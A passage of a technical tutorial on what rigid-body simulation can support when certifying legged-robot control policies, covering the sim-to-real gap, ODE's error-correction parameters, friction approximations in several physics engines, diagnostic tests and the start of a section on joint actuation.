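# Certifying robot control policies from rigid-body simulation: contact friction, joint damping and the gap to hardware

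## What a simulated safety test claims, and what the simulator computes

A rigid-body simulator is a program that predicts how a robot will move. It treats each part of the robot as a solid that never bends, and it computes the forces at the joints and at the points where the robot touches something. Engineers use such simulators to train and test policies. A policy is the program, learned or hand-written, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports that nearly all modern locomotion research trains a policy in simulation before moving it to hardware. Someone must then decide what a good result in the simulator lets them claim about the real robot.

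### A robot on a ramp

Suppose a legged robot must cross a ramp without falling. An engineer writes down the operating conditions the robot will meet, as ranges of slopes, surfaces, starting positions and loads. A computer draws 10,000 sets of conditions from those ranges and simulates the policy once in each, and the simulated robot crosses every time.

The safety property is the condition a run must satisfy to count as safe, in this case "does not fall". The failure rate is the probability that a run drawn from the stated operating conditions violates that property. Nothing in the simulator's equations corresponds to falling, so someone has to write a check on the numbers it computes, for instance that the torso stays a certain height above the surface. A robot that skids down the ramp upright on stiff legs would pass that check. *Physical AI* (2026) classes this kind of mismatch as an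 "objective gap" and gives the example of an insertion task in which a part passes the check because it reaches the right depth, but would not hold in a real fixture.

Suppose the check is sound. The 10,000 passes might still support any of three claims, and people slide from one to another easily.

The most modest claim is that the policy is safe in the simulator. If 10,000 independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the simulated failure rate is below about 0.03% (roughly three divided by the number of runs), but this doesn't bound the failure rate on hardware.

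An engineer with two candidate policies may want to claim that one will fall less often than the other on hardware. The simulator can support that claim even if it gets both failure rates wrong, as long as it ranks the policies correctly. An error that helps both policies about equally, such as a ramp surface with slightly too much grip, may not affect the ranking, but an error that only one policy depends on can change it.

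A safety case needs more than either of these. It needs the claim that on the real robot, under the stated conditions, the failure rate is below a stated number, say one in a thousand. Only this is certification as the word is used here: to certify a policy is to support a stated bound on its hardware failure rate, at a stated confidence and under stated conditions. (The legal procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the rules is a separate matter, conformity assessment.)

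A line of arithmetic shows why the step from simulator to hardware is hard:

hardware failure rate = simulated failure rate + (hardware failure rate − simulated failure rate)

Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure put the simulated failure rate below 0.03%, and a million would put it below 0.0003%. More runs don't reduce the difference between the simulated and hardware failure rates. If all the engineer knows is that this difference is at most five percentage points, the upper bound on the hardware failure rate is about 5%, and a hundred times more computing barely lowers it.

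The bracket is one instance of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the robot does under the same policy and conditions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that often share the name. Their "reality gap" is a difference between environments: from the same state and the same motor command, the simulated robot and the real one move on differently. Their "performance gap" belongs to a particular policy π, and they define it as

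G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the policy's expected score over a run. If a fall scores 1 and a safe crossing scores 0, J is the failure rate and G is the size of the bracket. The absolute value discards the sign, which for safety is the part that matters most. A simulator in which the robot falls too often is a nuisance; one in which it falls too seldom is dangerous.

The best argument for simulated testing also rests on this distinction. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that replicating the real world exactly is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer. A simulator can miscalculate the force on each foot and still predict correctly whether the robot falls. Simulation can also test conditions that hardware trials rarely cover. Running 10,000 two-minute crossings of a real ramp would take two weeks without a pause, and Bao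 and colleagues note that the disturbances most relevant to safety are rare on a physical robot.

The same survey also gives the opposing argument that small inaccuracies in contact stiffness, friction or terrain geometry can change the forces under the feet and the timing of the gait, and so destabilise a policy that otherwise works. *Physical AI* holds that closed-loop control amplifies any gap between simulation and hardware. The policy reacts to where the robot is, so an error in one instant changes the next command, which changes where the robot goes.

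Verification checks that a simulator solves its own equations correctly, and validation checks that those equations describe the physical robot well enough for the intended use. The forum post *DART upgraded from 6.13 to 6.16.6 in Linux Gazebo Jetty (gz-physics9)* describes a fault that verification should catch. In the physics engine DART, a joint that reached the end of its range could freeze there and never recover, even when commanded to move the other way. Engineers can find such a fault without a robot. A simulator can pass every verification check and still fail validation, because real links bend under load, real joints have play in them, and, as Aljalbout and colleagues add, a battery's voltage drops during hard acceleration, which reduces the available torque. Validation for one use also doesn't establish validity for another, so evidence that a simulator predicts walking on a level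 laboratory floor does not show that it predicts walking on a wet ramp.

### One simulation step

A simulator advances the motion in fixed time steps, often of about a millisecond. If a crossing lasts ten seconds, the 10,000 runs contain a hundred million steps, and each step repeats the same few operations. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into the dynamics of the robot's own parts, the detection of collisions, and the computation of contact forces. The description below follows the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), an open-source physics library that was long the usual engine for robot simulation.

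The program begins with collision detection, which returns a contact point, a direction perpendicular to the surface, and a depth of overlap for each foot at or near the ramp. The contact solver cannot correct a contact that is in the wrong place, and Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points in which none gave correct information in every test case. They note that the quality of the points matters especially at sharp edges on mesh shapes, and the top of a ramp is such an edge.

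Next the program writes joints and contacts as constraints, which are conditions on how the bodies may move, such as that a foot must not move into the ramp or that the shin and thigh must stay joined at the knee. ODE treats every part of the robot as a loose body, free to move in six ways, and uses constraints to hold the parts together. A hinge removes five of the six ways two parts can move relative to each other, so a robot with four legs and three hinges in each leg needs 60 conditions for its joints. If all four feet touch the ramp at one point each, every contact adds three conditions, one for pressing and two for friction, which brings the total to 72. In matrix form, the conditions are J v = c, where v holds the velocities of all the bodies and J has one row for each condition.

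The solver, the algorithm that computes the joint and contact forces, then looks for forces that will leave every condition satisfied at the end of the step. Hsu and Peters, in *Extending Open Dynamics Engine for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge*, write ODE's equation as

(J M⁻¹ Jᵀ) λ = c/Δt − J (v/Δt + M⁻¹ E)

Here M contains the masses and inertias, E contains the forces already acting (including gravity and motor forces), Δt is the time step, and λ lists the unknown constraint forces. Contact forces must also satisfy two limits. The ramp can push on a foot but cannot pull it, and friction cannot exceed a certain proportion of the pushing force.

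ODE offers two ways of solving this. The direct method takes time that grows with the cube of the number of conditions. QuickStep is faster. It goes through the conditions 20 times by default, improving the forces a little on each pass. ODE's *Manual* warns that QuickStep has poor accuracy for near-singular systems, in which some conditions nearly duplicate others. Its example is a robot with several legs standing on the ground, as in the ramp test. The suggested remedies include fewer contact points per foot, less friction and weaker motors. These changes make the simulation steadier but may make the model less like the robot.

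With the forces in hand, the program updates the velocities and only then the positions:

new velocity = old velocity + Δt × acceleration

new position = old position + Δt × new velocity

Using the new velocity in the second line makes the calculation more stable. Most simulation frameworks work this way, according to Beker and colleagues. ODE then discards all the contacts and detects them again at the start of the next step.

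Each simulation step leaves small errors, such as a foot slightly below the surface of the ramp or the two halves of a knee drifting apart. ODE has two parameters for handling these errors, and both appear in ODE test reports.

The error reduction parameter (ERP) is the fraction of the error that ODE is meant to remove in the next time step. The default is 0.2. If a foot is one millimetre too deep and the time step is one millisecond, the default sets a target correction of 0.2 millimetres, which requires an upward velocity of 0.2 metres per second. Constraint force mixing (CFM) sets how far a constraint gives way per unit of force on it. At zero the ramp is rigid, and it becomes softer as CFM increases.

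Together the two numbers amount to a spring and a damper. Rearranging the formulas in ODE's manual gives

spring stiffness = ERP / (Δt × CFM)

damping = (1 − ERP) / CFM

The stiffness of the ground depends on the time step as well as on ERP and CFM, so an engineer who halves the step for accuracy and leaves the other two alone also makes the ground twice as stiff. A later reader cannot work out how hard the ramp was from a test record that gives ERP and CFM without the time step. The default CFM also depends on how the user compiled the library, and is 10⁻⁵ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁰ in double. With a one-millisecond step and the default ERP, these give stiffnesses of 20 million and 2 trillion newtons per metre, both practically rigid under a walking robot. But the developers give typical values of CFM up to 1, at which the stiffness would be 200 newtons per metre and the robot would sink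 into the ramp.

Correcting overlap with ERP also adds energy that has no physical source, a side effect Hsu and Peters set out to remove. They start a box one centimetre inside the ground with ERP at 1. Removing the overlap in a single one-millisecond step requires a velocity of 10 metres per second. Unmodified ODE keeps that velocity afterwards, which is enough to throw the box about five metres into the air. Their modified version solves the equations twice, using the solution with the correction to move the box and the one without it to set the velocity for the next step. The box then comes to rest on the ground. The overlaps are much smaller for a walking robot, but every footfall can produce one.

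### ODE and its stated limits

Russell Smith began ODE in 2001. It was free, it handled jointed bodies and collisions in one library, and its simulations rarely became unstable, unlike those of many alternatives. By 2010 it was the most popular rigid-body engine in robot simulation.

The ODE manual states that the engine "emphasizes speed and stability over physical accuracy" and "should not be used for quantitative engineering" until a later release addresses the accuracy of its integrator, the part that performs the two updates above. The integrator is first-order, and its results are not particularly accurate unless the time step is small. Most current frameworks share this weakness because they use a first-order update of the same family. A user can check for the error by halving the step, adjusting ERP and CFM to keep the stiffness the same, and seeing whether the robot still crosses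 the ramp. The manual's warning is a reason not to compare a contact force from an ODE run with a limit in newtons. It matters less for questions such as whether the robot stays upright, provided that the answer stays the same with a smaller step.

The other complaints about ODE go back largely to *Extending Open Dynamics Engine for Robotics Simulation* (2010). Drumwright, Hsu, Koenig and Shell had used the engine for common tasks such as driving mobile robots and simple grasping, and they listed four shortcomings: it was computationally inefficient, it gave poor support for practical joint damping, its solver was not robust enough, and it approximated friction by a linearised rule. That rule is the friction pyramid, a flat-sided substitute for the Coulomb friction cone. The cone limits friction to at most a fixed multiple of the normal force, equally in every direction.

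The researchers wrote an extension for each problem and, because some of the aims conflict, tested the extensions on elementary physics and on robot tasks. Higher speed was compatible with useful joint damping, but using the full friction cone and guaranteeing that the solver would return a solution increased execution time. The friction pyramid was therefore a choice made for speed, and users who could accept a slower simulation could use the full cone instead.

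All four shortcomings listed in the paper are properties of the engine, not measured differences between a simulated robot and a real one. The list describes ODE as it stood in 2010. Hsu later worked on the version of ODE inside Gazebo, a widely used open-source robot simulator, for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams programmed a simulated Atlas humanoid. That version had a more stable form of joint damping but kept the friction pyramid.

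Simulating a humanoid in real time for the contest also required changes to ODE. Hsu and Peters chose an iterative solver because it was fast and robust, but conceded that without changes it was not accurate enough to simulate whole tasks reliably. It converged slowly at the ankle, for example, where the inertias of the connected parts differed by a factor of about 9,000, so they shifted inertia from one part to the other at every step. They demonstrated the change on a double pendulum with an inertia ratio above 6,000, using a one-millisecond step and 50 solver iterations. In unmodified ODE, the links spun through full turns about an axis on which they should not have rotated at all. With the change, the error stayed within 0.001 radians.

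This change clearly succeeds as verification, since the hinge now behaves as its equations require, but it complicates validation because the simulated robot's inertias now differ slightly from those its manufacturer supplied. Hsu and Peters acknowledge that the change could affect fast-spinning bodies, but report that they saw no problem from it during the contest.

### Which engines matter now

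ODE is still maintained, but with little activity. Its maintainer announced version 0.16.6 in January 2025, in a post that mainly covers build files and multi-threading (Derevenko (2025), *ODE 0.16.6 Released*). In March 2026 he proposed moving the project to GitHub. Open Hub's *Open Dynamics Engine* rates activity in the old repository as very low. The few changes made there in the year to November 2026 concern platforms and the relocation notice, not the physics.

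ODE was most widely used in robotics through Gazebo, which has largely replaced it. Gazebo's *New Feature Highlight* (2014) listed ODE as the default among four engines. That version, now called Gazebo Classic, reached the end of its five years of support in 2025, when the Gazebo team estimated that 67% of users had moved to the newer one. The new Gazebo runs DART by default, according to Gazebo's *Physics engines*, but DART's default collision detector there still comes from ODE. A test in current Gazebo may therefore use ODE to compute where the feet touch the ramp and DART to compute the contact forces. According to MathWorks, Webots, another established robot simulator, uses its own fork of ODE for both.

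Most learned policies now come from other engines. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes MuJoCo, a robotics research engine, as still widely used for control, locomotion and tasks with much contact. The survey puts NVIDIA's Isaac tools, which run on its PhysX engine, at the centre of large-scale parallel simulation on graphics processors. Drake, an open-source robotics toolbox, is another option for planning and control. Newton, the newest of these engines, is a joint project of Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. It is a framework for several solvers, and *Isaac Lab* (2025) names a graphics-processor version of MuJoCo as the primary one. In Isaac Sim, PhysX remains the default and Newton is an alternative, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend*. These sources don't give market shares, but they leave little doubt that a policy submitted for testing today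 is more likely to come from MuJoCo or PhysX than from ODE.

The ODE case applies to some engines more than others. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) groups PhysX with ODE and Bullet as engines made mainly to produce visually plausible motion for animation and games. MuJoCo and Drake instead enforce the full friction cone and find the contact forces by convex optimisation. This removes the friction pyramid's errors, but Beker and colleagues show that convex approximations of contact can make a sliding body lift off slightly or a resting one creep. MuJoCo and DART also describe a robot by its joint angles, so a simulated knee cannot drift apart as it can in ODE.

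Numerical precision has, if anything, fallen with the move to graphics processors. ODE's developers warn that single precision reduces accuracy and stability. The graphics-processor solvers for Newton that *Kamino* (2026) compares all work in single precision only, whereas ordinary MuJoCo uses double by default. In their usual simulations of legged robots, all the engines named here treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid.

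That shared assumption limits the common check of training a policy in an Isaac simulator and then running it in MuJoCo, whose physics engineers often consider more faithful. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this practice as free of physical risk but not enough to resolve the sim-to-real gap. If the ramp policy falls in MuJoCo, the engineer has learned something useful with little effort. If it passes in both engines, the result rules out dependence on the quirks of one solver, but not errors that both engines share.

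## How simulators approximate contact friction

At every time step, a simulator must calculate how hard and in which direction the ramp pushes on each foot. Mechanics has accepted laws for an idealised version of this problem, but most engines replace one of them with something easier to compute, which can give a simulated foot more or less grip than a real one.

### The ideal laws

Take a single foot touching the ramp at one point. Let f_n be the force with which the ramp pushes the foot away from its surface, and f_t the friction force along the surface. Let v_n be the speed at which the foot leaves the surface at the end of the step, and v_t its velocity along the surface. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, build ideal rigid contact from three laws. The first, the Signorini condition, forbids penetration:

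f_n ≥ 0,  v_n ≥ 0,  f_n × v_n = 0

The last condition means that a foot that is lifting off feels no force. The second law is the Coulomb friction cone, with μ as the friction coefficient:

|f_t| ≤ μ f_n

The third, the maximum dissipation principle, applies once the foot slides. Friction is then at its limit and points exactly against the motion:

f_t = −μ f_n v_t / |v_t|

These laws describe how contacts behave at the scale of a robot without explaining the cause. Beker and colleagues trace friction to microscopic high points on the two surfaces, which stick, deform and interlock in ways far too detailed for a robot simulator to compute.

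The contact laws are easy to apply to one foot with a known load, since the foot must stick, slide or lift off. A whole robot is harder because the force on each foot depends on which case applies, but the case depends on the foot's velocity at the end of the step, which depends on the force. Friction on one foot also changes the load on the others through the body, so the
cases can't be solved one foot at a time. Four feet with three cases each give 81 combinations, and a humanoid with eight contact points has 6,561.

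Beker and colleagues identify two unknowns that make the problem hard, the direction in which each sliding contact will slide and the friction limit at each contact. If both were known in advance, the rest would be a convex problem, which standard methods solve reliably. Otherwise the problem is nonconvex, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in a manageable time as the number of contacts grows. There may be no solution, for example when a body is wedged between opposing surfaces, or several sets of contact forces may satisfy the laws. An engine that must produce an answer a thousand times per simulated second therefore solves a simpler problem.

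### ODE's fixed friction limit

ODE offers two approximations. By default, unless the programmer sets a flag, μ is the largest friction force, in newtons, that the contact can exert along each of two perpendicular directions on the surface, rather than a coefficient. This limit does not depend on the normal force. According to the manual, the default is "rather non physical", but ODE keeps it because it requires the least computation.

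Suppose a 40 kg robot stands evenly on four feet on level ground, so that each foot carries about 98 newtons. With a true friction coefficient of 0.5, each foot can resist 49 newtons of sideways force, and the engineer enters 49 newtons as the simulator's friction limit for each foot. That limit stays fixed when the robot walks and the load on each foot changes. A foot that carries half the robot's weight, about 196 newtons, should resist up to 98 newtons but slips at 49 in the simulation. A foot about to lift off, with 10 newtons on it, should slip at 5 newtons but also resists up to 49.

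The ramp exposes the same fault. On a slope of angle θ, gravity pulls the standing robot downhill with a force proportional to sin θ and presses it against the surface with a force proportional to cos θ. Under Coulomb's law the feet hold as long as

tan θ ≤ μ

which for a coefficient of 0.5 means up to 26.6 degrees. The fixed limit doesn't fall as the slope takes load off the feet, so in the simulator they hold as long as sin θ ≤ 0.5, up to 30 degrees. That is the result when downhill lies along one of the two friction directions. When it lies midway between them, both limits act together and the feet hold to 45 degrees.

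If an engineer enters 0.5 for this setting, expecting it to be a coefficient, the simulator limits friction to half a newton and the robot obviously slides. Entering infinity, which the manual allows for contacts that never slip, is a harder mistake to notice. The robot can still topple, but its feet won't slide on any slope or surface, so a "does not fall" test on slippery ramps will pass without testing whether the robot can cope with slipping.

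### The friction pyramid

Setting the flag `dContactApprox1` turns μ back into a ratio. ODE then applies the friction pyramid, the linearised rule that Drumwright and colleagues counted among the engine's shortcomings. It limits friction separately along the two directions:

|f_1| ≤ μ f_n,  |f_2| ≤ μ f_n

Seen from above, the friction forces allowed by Coulomb's law fill a circle, and those allowed by the pyramid fill the square drawn around it. The two limits agree at the middle of each side, but at the corners the pyramid allows √2 times as much friction, about 41% too much. The pyramid therefore never underestimates the grip available to a standing foot under its load.

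With a friction pyramid and a coefficient of 0.5, the simulated foot starts to slip at the correct ramp angle, 26.6 degrees, if downhill lies along one of the pyramid's friction directions. If downhill is at 45 degrees to those directions, the foot holds as long as the ramp angle θ satisfies tan θ ≤ √2 × 0.5, which allows up to 35.3 degrees. On a 30-degree ramp, gravity pulls the 40 kg robot downhill with 196 newtons. Real friction can supply at most 170 newtons, so the real robot accelerates downhill at about 0.66 metres per second squared and slides 1.3 metres in two seconds. The pyramid allows up to 240 newtons in the diagonal direction, so the simulated robot stands still and the policy passes a test that it would fail on hardware.

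This also happens when the slope isn't exactly diagonal. At an angle φ from the nearer friction direction, the pyramid behaves like a cone with coefficient μ / cos φ. On the 30-degree ramp, the simulated robot holds whenever φ is between 30 and 45 degrees, which covers a third of all possible orientations. If the programmer doesn't set the first friction direction, ODE picks one, and the resulting orientation is "unpredictable", according to its manual. Rotating the ramp and the robot together about a vertical axis can change a failure into a pass, even though the physical situation is the same.

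Pointing the first friction direction downhill removes the error for a robot standing still. But when a robot brakes while walking across the slope, the friction force on its feet is diagonal to the friction directions, so the simulator again gives them too much grip.

The pyramid also deflects sliding bodies. Friction on a sliding contact reaches its limit along both axes at once, so it points towards a corner of the square whatever the direction of motion. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube launched straight across a plane, the pyramid made it veer to one side. A block that slides exactly along the diagonal keeps its course but stops in 71% of the correct distance. Adding faces to the pyramid makes it more accurate but requires more computing. With eight faces, the largest error falls to 8% and the ramp limit to 28.4 degrees.

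Beker and colleagues note that the pyramid also turns the contact problem into one that always has a solution, which a direct method can find exactly, whereas other methods only approach their solutions. An engineer can make the pyramid conservative by dividing μ by √2. The square then fits inside the circle, and the simulated foot slips somewhere between 19.5 and 26.6 degrees, depending on orientation. Lowering μ helps only where slipping is the hazard, and a robot that trips because its toe catches on the surface needs a test with high friction.

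### Friction limits from the wrong normal forces

ODE has to set the friction limit, μ f_n, before it has solved for the normal force f_n. According to the manual, it first computes the normal forces as if every contact were frictionless and uses them to set the limits. It then solves the whole system again with the limits fixed, even though the normal forces change in the second solution.

A box shows the error. It weighs 10 kg, is 40 centimetres wide, and has its centre of mass 20 centimetres above the floor. Someone pushes it horizontally at that height with a force of 40 newtons. Without friction, the push wouldn't tip the box, because it acts through the centre of mass, and the front and rear edges would each carry 49 newtons. With friction, the floor holds the base back while the push acts 20 centimetres higher. This tips the box forwards and moves 20 newtons of load from the rear edge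 to the front, so the front edge carries 69 newtons and the rear edge 29. ODE still calculates its friction limits as if each edge carried 49 newtons.

If both edges rest on the same surface, the two errors cancel and the box as a whole starts to slide at the right push. They don't cancel if the front edge rests on a wet patch with a friction coefficient of 0.1 and the rear edge on dry rubber with a coefficient of 0.8. With friction limits computed from frictionless loads, the simulated box holds until the push reaches 44 newtons. The real box slides at 33 newtons because the push takes load off the rear edge, which has the better grip. At a push of 40 newtons, the real box slides but the simulated one stays still, with friction at its rear edge equal to 1.2 times the normal force there, even though the coefficient is 0.8. Checking the simulated contact forces would therefore reveal the error.

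On the ramp, gravity pulls the robot downhill at the height of its body, so extra load moves onto the downhill feet. ODE's friction limits overstate the robot's total grip if those feet are on a wet patch and the uphill feet are on dry ground, and understate it if the surfaces are swapped.

Whether a given test has this fault depends on the solver. *ODE Solvers*, a wiki page about an older revision of the code, agrees with the manual about the direct method. That solver deals first with the conditions that do not involve friction. When it reaches the first friction condition, it computes a friction limit from the normal force at the same contact. QuickStep instead pulls each force back into its allowed range at every update, so the friction limits can follow the normal forces as they settle. The error from outdated limits should therefore shrink with more passes, though stopping after 20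 introduces other errors.

Both solvers must handle the normal forces before the friction that depends on them. According to ODE's changelog, a fix in March 2013 stopped QuickStep's random reordering from mixing the two. A patch proposed in December 2018 in the bug report *deteriorated stability of simulations* concerns the same ordering. According to a comment in the code there, the conditions without friction must still come first, so the broad scheme survived at least until then. An engineer can test a current build, such as the 0.16.6 release that Debian's *ode* page lists in the stable distribution, with the two-surface box. The test is to align the friction directions with the push, raise the force slowly under each solver, and see whether the box moves near 33 newtons or near 44.

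These questions apply beyond old ODE tests. Bullet's direct-solver file, *btDantzigLCP.cpp*, carries ODE's copyright notice. Beker and colleagues put DART in the same class as ODE and list PhysX under the pyramid formulation, but they warn that every engine customises its solver and that such labels are approximate. Current Gazebo runs DART by default and Isaac Sim runs PhysX, so their results should get the same check on orientation.

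### What newer engines give up instead

Drake keeps the round cone, as does MuJoCo when the user selects its elliptic cone. Both use the cone relaxation, which gives up part of the no-penetration law to make the problem convex. The exact equations contain a term, called the de Saxcé correction, that lets a body slide without rising. Without it, a sliding contact obeys

v_n + gap/Δt = μ |v_t|

where the gap is the distance between the surfaces and Δt is the time step. In the exact version the right-hand side is zero. Here it is positive whenever the body slides, so the body rises until the gap alone balances the equation:

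hover distance = Δt × μ × sliding speed

With a time step of 1 millisecond, a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the body hovers 0.4 millimetres above the surface while contact force still acts on it. This gap is smaller than the unevenness of most floors. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.8 and a speed of 3 metres per second, the body hovers at 12 millimetres and could pass over a seam that would catch a real foot. Le Lidec and colleagues say it is still debated whether this effect rules out the relaxation for robotics.

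When a contact sticks, its sliding speed is zero, so it doesn't hover and the relaxed and exact laws agree. With the cone relaxation, sliding on the ramp starts at 26.6 degrees in every orientation.

MuJoCo and Drake also add regularisation, a small artificial softness that guarantees a single answer. Softness along the surface has an awkward side effect. A regularised contact cannot supply any friction while everything is at rest, so a foot that needs friction to stay put must move a little to get it. In the simplest form of the equations, with R as the amount of softness, the foot creeps at

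creep speed = Δt × R × |f_t|

Beker and colleagues give the example of a simulated pen held between two fingers, which slips downwards however hard the fingers press. Le Lidec and colleagues saw a related effect in a standing quadruped with soft contacts. When they pushed it sideways, it oscillated along the ground, although dry friction should have held it still. They also object that MuJoCo has no physical reason for setting the softness as a fraction of a quantity in its own equations, and they consider Drake's choice more physical.

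Creep makes a simulated contact hold less well than a real one. It hardly affects a ten-second crossing of the ramp, but a robot that must stand on the slope for an hour, or a gripper that must hold a part for several minutes, may fail in simulation and succeed on hardware. For a safety claim about slipping, this error is less dangerous than the reverse, in which the contact holds in simulation and slips on hardware.

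RaiSim, a simulator developed for robotics, restores the no-penetration law. When its solver classifies a contact as sliding, it limits the search to forces that give the foot no velocity away from the surface. This keeps the foot down, but friction no longer points exactly against the motion. Le Lidec and colleagues derive the size of this error, which is zero when a push along the surface produces no motion perpendicular to the surface. A bent leg seldom meets this condition. The solver must also predict whether each contact will stick, slide or lift off, and a wrong prediction can prevent it from finding a solution.

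The two surveys disagree about RaiSim. Beker and colleagues list it among the engines that solve the exact laws, one contact at a time. Le Lidec and colleagues, who had to rebuild the solver from its published description because the code is closed, conclude that it breaks the third law. Their derivation seems the better guide because it is specific, while Beker and colleagues warn that their list matches each engine only to its nearest category. RaiSim was still one of the first simulators from which learned policies transferred to real four-legged robots, so an inexact friction law evidently doesn't prevent transfer, at least for the gaits and surfaces in those trials.

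### When the choice of contact model changed the result

Physics engines usually differ in their collision detectors and integrators as well as their contact models, so comparing engines does not isolate the effect of the contact model. Le Lidec and colleagues isolated it by implementing the main contact solvers in one program, with shared code for everything else. They compared only simulations, so their results show how much the models differ from one another but not how far any of them is from a real robot.

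The first test was a cube sliding across a plane, for which a formula gives the correct energy loss. With the cone relaxation, the cube bounced up and down and its energy clearly differed from the formula. The RaiSim model came closer but removed too little energy, and only the solver for the exact laws matched the formula closely.

In a second test, the researchers dragged a 1 kg cube across a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4, using a force that grew from 0 to 20 newtons within a second. By the end the cube would be moving at about 6.5 metres per second, faster than most robots slide objects, and the researchers say they chose high speeds to make the effects visible. The cone relaxation's path differed from the exact one by an amount proportional to the time step. The paths under the exact and RaiSim models changed little with the time step. RaiSim's cube slid too fast because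 of its friction law, so changing the time step would not correct the error.

The researchers then simulated Solo-12, a small quadruped with 12 joints, walking under a controller that repeatedly replans the motion. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's walking speed, because its feet mostly stuck and the laws give the same result when feet stick. On bumpy ground with a roughness of 10 centimetres and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under the RaiSim model and the cone relaxation differed significantly from the speed under the exact laws.

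Given the result on flat ground, the contact model is probably not the weak point of a simulated test on level, grippy ground, and disputing it would waste effort. The result on bumpy ground is harder to use. The exact laws are not a perfect reference there, because their solver sometimes ran out of iterations before it converged. The bumpy ground also had low friction, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The study also compared walking speeds, not falls. A model that gets the speed wrong may still correctly predict whether the robot stays up, although a disagreement about speed is reason enough to investigate.

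### What Coulomb's law leaves out

Even a solver that followed all three laws exactly would be limited by Coulomb's law, which treats contact as a point, while a real foot presses on a patch. A round patch with a radius of 2 centimetres, an even load of 100 newtons and a friction coefficient of 0.5 resists twisting with about 0.7 newton-metres of torque. A single contact point does not resist twisting, so a simulated robot can pivot too freely on one foot. An engineer can spread several contact points over the foot or add a separate resistance to twisting. ODE added rolling and spinning friction of this kind in December 2013, according to its changelog, so older tests lack it.

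In the form given above, the law also uses a single μ for the whole surface, regardless of speed, temperature or how long the foot has rested in place. Real rubber often needs more force to start sliding than to keep sliding. Dust can reduce contact between the sole and the ramp, and a film of water can carry part of the load, more so as the foot moves faster. Soles also wear smooth over months. A simulator accounts for these effects only if someone adds them, usually by drawing μ from a range rather than by modelling the water or dust.

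Uncertainty about the friction coefficient can matter as much as the choice of contact model. The foot slips on a ramp at 21.8 degrees if the coefficient is 0.4, and at 31.0 degrees if it is 0.6. An engineer who assumes 0.6 when the true value is 0.5 will wrongly certify the policy for a 30-degree ramp, even if the simulator models contact perfectly. Engineers can correct this by measuring the surface's friction and fitting the simulator's friction values to data from the real robot.

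### Finding out what a given test used

An engineer can distinguish most of these models by tilting a plane until a block on it slides, even without access to the engine's code. The table gives the angle at which a block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 should start to slide. The last row assumes that the engineer set the fixed limit to half the block's weight.

| Friction rule | Downhill along a friction direction | Downhill at 45° to both | Block twice as heavy |
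|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb cone or cone relaxation | 26.6° | 26.6° | no change |
| ODE's pyramid | 26.6° | 35.3° | no change |
| MuJoCo's pyramid | 26.6° | 19.5° | no change |
| ODE's fixed limit | 30.0° | 45.0° | slides at 14.5° and 20.7° |

MuJoCo's friction pyramid lies inside the friction cone rather than around it, so it gives too little grip in directions diagonal to the pyramid's axes. The pyramid has long been MuJoCo's default, so a model that doesn't specify the elliptic cone has probably used it.

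The following procedure works for a new test and, if the records are good enough, for an old one.

1. Write down the engine, its version, the solver and the time step, and find the code that creates contacts. In ODE, look for `dContactApprox1`. OpenSimulator's *ODEContactConstraint 8cpp source* is a typical example, with one line that selects the pyramid and leaves the friction directions to ODE. If the flag is missing, the test used the fixed limit.

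2. Run the tilting block with the same settings. Turn the slope about a vertical axis in steps of 15 degrees, and note the lowest and highest angles at which the block slides. If they differ, friction depends on direction. Then double the block's weight and repeat. To look for creep, leave the block for a simulated minute on a slope of 20 degrees, where it ought to stay put.

3. Take the contact forces from the safety test itself and compute |f_t| / (μ f_n) for each foot at each step. A value above 1 means that the simulated foot used grip a real one would not have. This check needs no new runs, but it relies on the logged forces. ODE's changelog mentions a fault in QuickStep's force feedback that lasted until August 2013, and even a sound solver may divide the load between the feet in an arbitrary way.

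4. Log how fast each loaded foot moves along the surface, ignoring slow creep. If the feet stay put and the ratio stays well below 1, the task doesn't depend on sliding, and the remaining question about friction is whether μ is right. On a 15-degree ramp with a coefficient of 0.5, for instance, a standing robot uses only 54% of the available grip.

5. If the feet do slide, or come close to it, repeat the test with half the time step, with μ at the bottom of its plausible range, and in an engine with a different contact model. In ODE, divide μ by √2 as well. If the robot crosses in some of these runs and falls in others, the simulator cannot decide the matter, and the engineer needs trials on a real ramp with that surface.

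## How joint damping and joint friction are simulated

A robot with plenty of grip can still fall on the ramp if a knee straightens too slowly or swings too far. Both errors depend on how the policy's command becomes joint motion. Simulators usually simplify this process, often by applying exactly the torque the controller requests. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia et al., 2026) calls the resulting error the actuation gap and describes it as a primary source of mismatch between simulated and real robots.

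### What a real joint does

Most electric joints have a motor that spins fast with little torque and a gearbox that turns this into slower motion with more torque. The gearbox also magnifies the motor's inertia. If the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint and its rotor has inertia J, the rotor adds N² × J to the inertia at the joint. This added inertia is usually called "armature" in simulator settings. A rotor with inertia 0.00001 kg m² behind a 100:1 gearbox adds 0.1 kg m², which is comparable to the inertia of a robot's lower leg.

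The available torque falls as the motor speeds up, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply. Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators*, use the standard formula for a DC motor:

τ = (k/R) × U − (k²/R) × ω

Here U is the voltage applied to the motor, R the resistance of its windings, k its torque constant and ω its speed. At a high enough speed, the motor's torque falls to zero.

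Friction in the motor and gears takes away part of what remains. Duclusaud and colleagues treat it as a limit, the largest torque that friction can supply against the motion. One of their fuller models is

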